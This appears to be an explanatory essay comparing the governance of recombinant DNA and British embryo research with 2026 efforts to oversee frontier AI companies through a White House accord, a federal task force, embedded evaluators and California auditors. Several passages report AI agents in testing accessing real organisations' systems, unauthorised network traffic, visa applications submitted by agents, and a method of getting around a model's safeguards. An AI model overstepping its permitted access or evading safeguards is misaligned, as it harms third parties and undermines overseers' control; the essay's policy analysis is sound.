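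In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although the letter had no legal force. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and the moratorium lasted only seven months. Anyone who broke it would also have struggled to take credit for the work, because publishing the results would have revealed the breach.

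The moratorium ended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them scientists. They agreed that most experiments could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mainly with laboratory safety, which its participants knew best.

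Berg's letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical security, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks.

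A scientist first described an experiment to a safety committee at her own university, and the university assured the NIH that its facilities were secure enough. The national committee, a standing body, considered experiments that the guidelines did not clearly cover and requests for exceptions. It advised the director of the NIH, who made the decision.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were enforceable because a university that broke them could lose its NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost several federal grants and his post as division head.

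The NIH was much better at punishing violations than at finding them. In early 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version, but the public learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it that September.

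A funder's threat to withdraw money does little if nobody checks whether researchers are reporting what they should. This weakness was still present in 1999, when 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial and the NIH asked researchers running similar trials for their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills, and new evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to spread among people. The guidelines remained in force because the NIH could make compliance a condition of its grants without a new law.

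Critics had complained from the start that the people who wanted to do the experiments were writing the rules. The committee soon gained a political scientist, and at the end of 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it to 25 members and reserved several seats for people who knew about law, ethics, public health or the environment. Each university's safety committee also had to include at least two people with no other connection to the university. It is hard to tell how much difference the new members made, because the same revision also relaxed many of the rules.

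The main gap in the guidelines' coverage was private industry. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976 and did not depend on NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind it. The NIH later invited companies to register voluntarily and promised to protect their trade secrets. Some did more than the law required. The drug company Eli Lilly, which wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, asked the committee for permission to exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on cultures. Lilly would eventually need federal approval to sell the insulin, and a company that had ignored the accepted safety standard would have had a weak case in court after an accident. But outsiders could not reliably tell whether every company was following the guidelines.

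In February 1977, on the advice of a panel of local citizens, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. The city needed a law to cover companies as well as universities.

### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. The technique also allowed scientists to study human embryos in the laboratory, and no British law governed this research. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Seven of its 16 members were doctors or scientists, but only one, Anne McLaren, was a research embryologist. The other nine included a theologian, lawyers and social workers.

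The committee reported in July 1984. It recommended allowing research on an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new statutory body with a lay chair, and making it a crime to go past that limit. At about 14 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks where the body will form. An embryo can split into twins before then but not normally afterwards, so some people argued that no individual existed until that point.

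The committee's members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and they did not claim that biology proved the limit right. Warnock thought the public needed a precise line, whatever people's reasons for accepting it, and counting days was simpler than deciding whether an embryo could feel pain. The committee approved creating embryos for research by only nine votes to seven. Three of the seven dissenters opposed all research on embryos, and the other four opposed creating embryos for research. The committee published the dissents with its report.

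The government did not legislate at once, and opponents of embryo research nearly passed a ban first. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned the research altogether, but the bill later ran out of parliamentary time. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council (the main public funder of British medical research) and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London who was not a doctor, chaired it, and its members included other lay people.

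The authority published guidelines based on Warnock's report, visited clinics and laboratories, and licensed those that met its standards. It also limited how many embryos a doctor should normally transfer to a patient, because multiple pregnancies are dangerous. Ian Craft, who ran a private IVF clinic in London, publicly objected that the doctor and patient should decide the number. The authority could withdraw his clinic's licence, but it could not stop him practising medicine.

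A voluntary licence still mattered to scientists and clinics. The Medical Research Council could refuse to fund scientists without one. Private clinics could rely on patients' fees instead, but their doctors depended on colleagues for referrals, hospital posts and professional standing, and the Royal College had helped to write the rules. Everyone in the field also had reason to fear that one scandal would revive Powell's ban, and by complying they could show Parliament that regulated research was possible.

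In 1989 the authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to remind ministers that they had yet to replace it. The Commons voted by 364 to 193 in April 1990 to permit embryo research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. The Act made keeping an embryo past the limit punishable by up to ten years in prison. A statutory regulator took over licensing in August 1991.

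The voluntary years barely tested the 14-day limit, because nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. Researchers did not come close until 2016, when two teams stopped their experiments at about 13 days because of the limit. The authority's rules on patients were better tested, since some doctors wanted to transfer more embryos than the rules allowed and could easily have done so.

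### Would the same pressures work on AI companies?

At first, few people could do recombinant DNA or embryo research. A funder or a profession could punish them, colleagues could often see what they had done, and many of them expected a law. Two successful panels are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered most. Researchers also gave up fairly little by complying, because the NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence became more reassuring and no embryologist could yet keep an embryo alive long enough to reach the British limit.

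Frontier AI also has few practitioners, if one counts companies. Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this makes frontier developers relatively easy to govern without a large new bureaucracy. But some of them are Chinese, and American panels have little power over those. The rest are rivals with far more to lose from a delay than Berg's colleagues had. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a laboratory that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

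A joint pause would avoid that problem but might break competition law, which was not a concern for the biologists who agreed to postpone an experiment in 1974. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

AI companies have no funder like the NIH. Their money comes from customers and investors, who mostly want better models soon. According to an estimate from the news site The Information, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. No profession can take the NIH's place either, because engineers need no licence to train a model and have no equivalent of a medical college that could damage their careers. The nuclear operators' inspection body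 had a similar weakness and depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

Violations in AI are also much harder to check for than an embryo's age. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems (Rosenbacke and colleagues describe both cases). If developers can miss such incidents in their own records, a visiting panel would probably miss them too.

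The prospect of a law is a more promising source of pressure. California and New York have already passed frontier safety laws, and Democrats who want a federal one will control Congress from January 2027. But President Trump can veto their bills, and few AI companies can think a total ban on their work is likely, whereas British embryologists had seen the Commons vote for one. AI companies have a reason to look responsible, but a weaker reason to accept burdensome rules.

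### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to make sure the monitoring worked, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and give an independent committee of the board responsibility for fixing any problems.

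Under the accord, the companies that signed it will meet to agree on standards among themselves. It appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies conceded only that their promises might one day belong in law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

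Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set some deadlines. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, because journalists and legislators can ask why a company has no auditor in January. They will find it much harder to tell whether an auditor that the company chose and pays has been thorough.

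The accord has no penalty for a company that refuses an audit or ignores its results, though other laws might supply one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a company that advertised an audit it never had. Investors could also sue a company that sells shares to the public if it misled them about its controls. Both remedies apply only to false statements, so a company could avoid them by openly abandoning its promise.

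The federal government showed in June that it could impose a much heavier burden. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under export control rules, requiring the company to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used its models Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Bloomberg). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for its customers.

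The government imposed export limits on Anthropic after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The Commerce Department eased some of these limits on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 to approved partners first.

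The restrictions put far more pressure on a developer than the threat of a bad audit would, and they took effect without a new act of Congress. But it is uncertain whether export law allows the government to control access to models this way. The letter was private, so other companies could not learn from it exactly what would bring the same treatment, whereas universities could learn in advance from the NIH's guidelines what would put their grants at risk. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to designate it a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. A company in that position might find it hard to tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous model or to a wider dispute.

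### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice-chairs are the head of the FTC, a senior Pentagon official and the director of the federal personnel office. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force is not an expert commission, since serving officials run it, but at its first official meeting, on 15 October, it agreed to commission a report from one, the president's council of science advisers, on cyber security, biological risks and control of models.

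Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the force's 120 days from the meeting at which it adopted its charter, which would make its recommendations to the president due on 12 February 2027. The force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but their first meeting did not discuss new rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards.

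In an early case for the task force, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies repair their systems. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he used the case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports.

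Clayton's task force has no enforcement powers of its own and can only coordinate agencies that do, such as the FTC, which can investigate a company, and the Pentagon, which can stop buying from it. The Justice Department created a companion task force on 5 November, but it deals with foreign states, criminal gangs and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A general duty to report incidents would probably need a statute. Clayton may also let the industry create its own standards organisation, similar to the one Demis Hassabis proposed in July (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

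Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. The history of recombinant DNA oversight only partly supports her criticism. The NIH's committee lasted for decades without a law of its own, but it was backed by the NIH's grants and had published rules to apply. The force does not yet have either, and its first task ends in February.

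### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Such access could remedy the poor visibility that weakened the NIH's supervision. An evaluator who works in the building every day may learn about a failed test or an escaped agent before the company decides whether to disclose it.

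Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, an embedded evaluator can detect problems and challenge decisions, but leaves intervention and accountability to the company.

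Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory start by publishing who can halt training or a release, when that person last used or tested the power, and how long it takes to build a system and to check it. A contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a model, and a law could make the arrangement permanent. They studied fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to stock exchange trading halts, and found that almost all had begun as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision also started by agreement before statutes made it binding. But because the list includes only mechanisms that survived, it cannot show how many promising first steps failed.

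Publicity is probably an evaluator's most effective way to put pressure on a company. A public warning that managers had overruled safety staff could alarm customers, employees and investors, especially at Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in June. That works only if the evaluator can publish without the company's approval and without losing access as a result. A contract that guaranteed both would be more valuable than a promise of employee-level access alone.

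### California's independent verifiers

California has enacted its scheme, but most of it is voluntary for developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion act, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

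California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organisations". Neither act requires developers to hire an auditor, though an audit can help reduce a developer's liability if its AI causes harm (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026).

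Ball had proposed a stronger version of this bargain in 2025. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a higher standard of care. A developer that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers would compete, so that no single set of rules became entrenched while the technology changed. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier, so the plan includes safeguards against this.

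The incentive in both designs depends on how much a developer fears being sued. It may be strong when a company's model helps a customer commit fraud, because the victims can show what they lost. It is weaker when a model escapes but hurts nobody, and nearly useless when the damages from a catastrophe would exceed everything the company owns. A court also acts after the harm, whereas the British authority inspected a laboratory before licensing it.

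Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could check. For now, California's main power over frontier developers still comes from SB 53, a 2025 law that lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own published safety framework.

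| Arrangement | What it can require of a developer | Who could make refusal costly |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing legally binding | Federal agencies using other powers, or customers and investors |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing in its own name | The agencies its members run, including the FTC and the Pentagon |
| Evaluators inside companies | Whatever access the company has agreed to give | The public and investors, if the evaluator is free to publish |
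| California's verifiers | Nothing unless the developer opts in | Courts, if a developer without an audit has a weaker defence after harm |

### Attaching conditions to public money

The federal government could copy the NIH more closely by buying AI only from developers that accept an independent auditor, report incidents promptly and let evaluators publish. It might be able to do much of this without a new act of Congress, although a company could challenge conditions that had little to do with the purchase.

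The contract conditions would need to cover the whole company. From the end of 1978, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects that private donors paid for. Ball argues for regulating frontier companies rather than individual models, partly because companies update their models often. A contract that applies to the whole company could also cover models that a developer never releases.

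An audit requirement tied to government contracts would have the same gap as the NIH's guidelines. A developer that earned enough from private customers could give up its government contracts and refuse the auditor, just as Genentech could have ignored the NIH.
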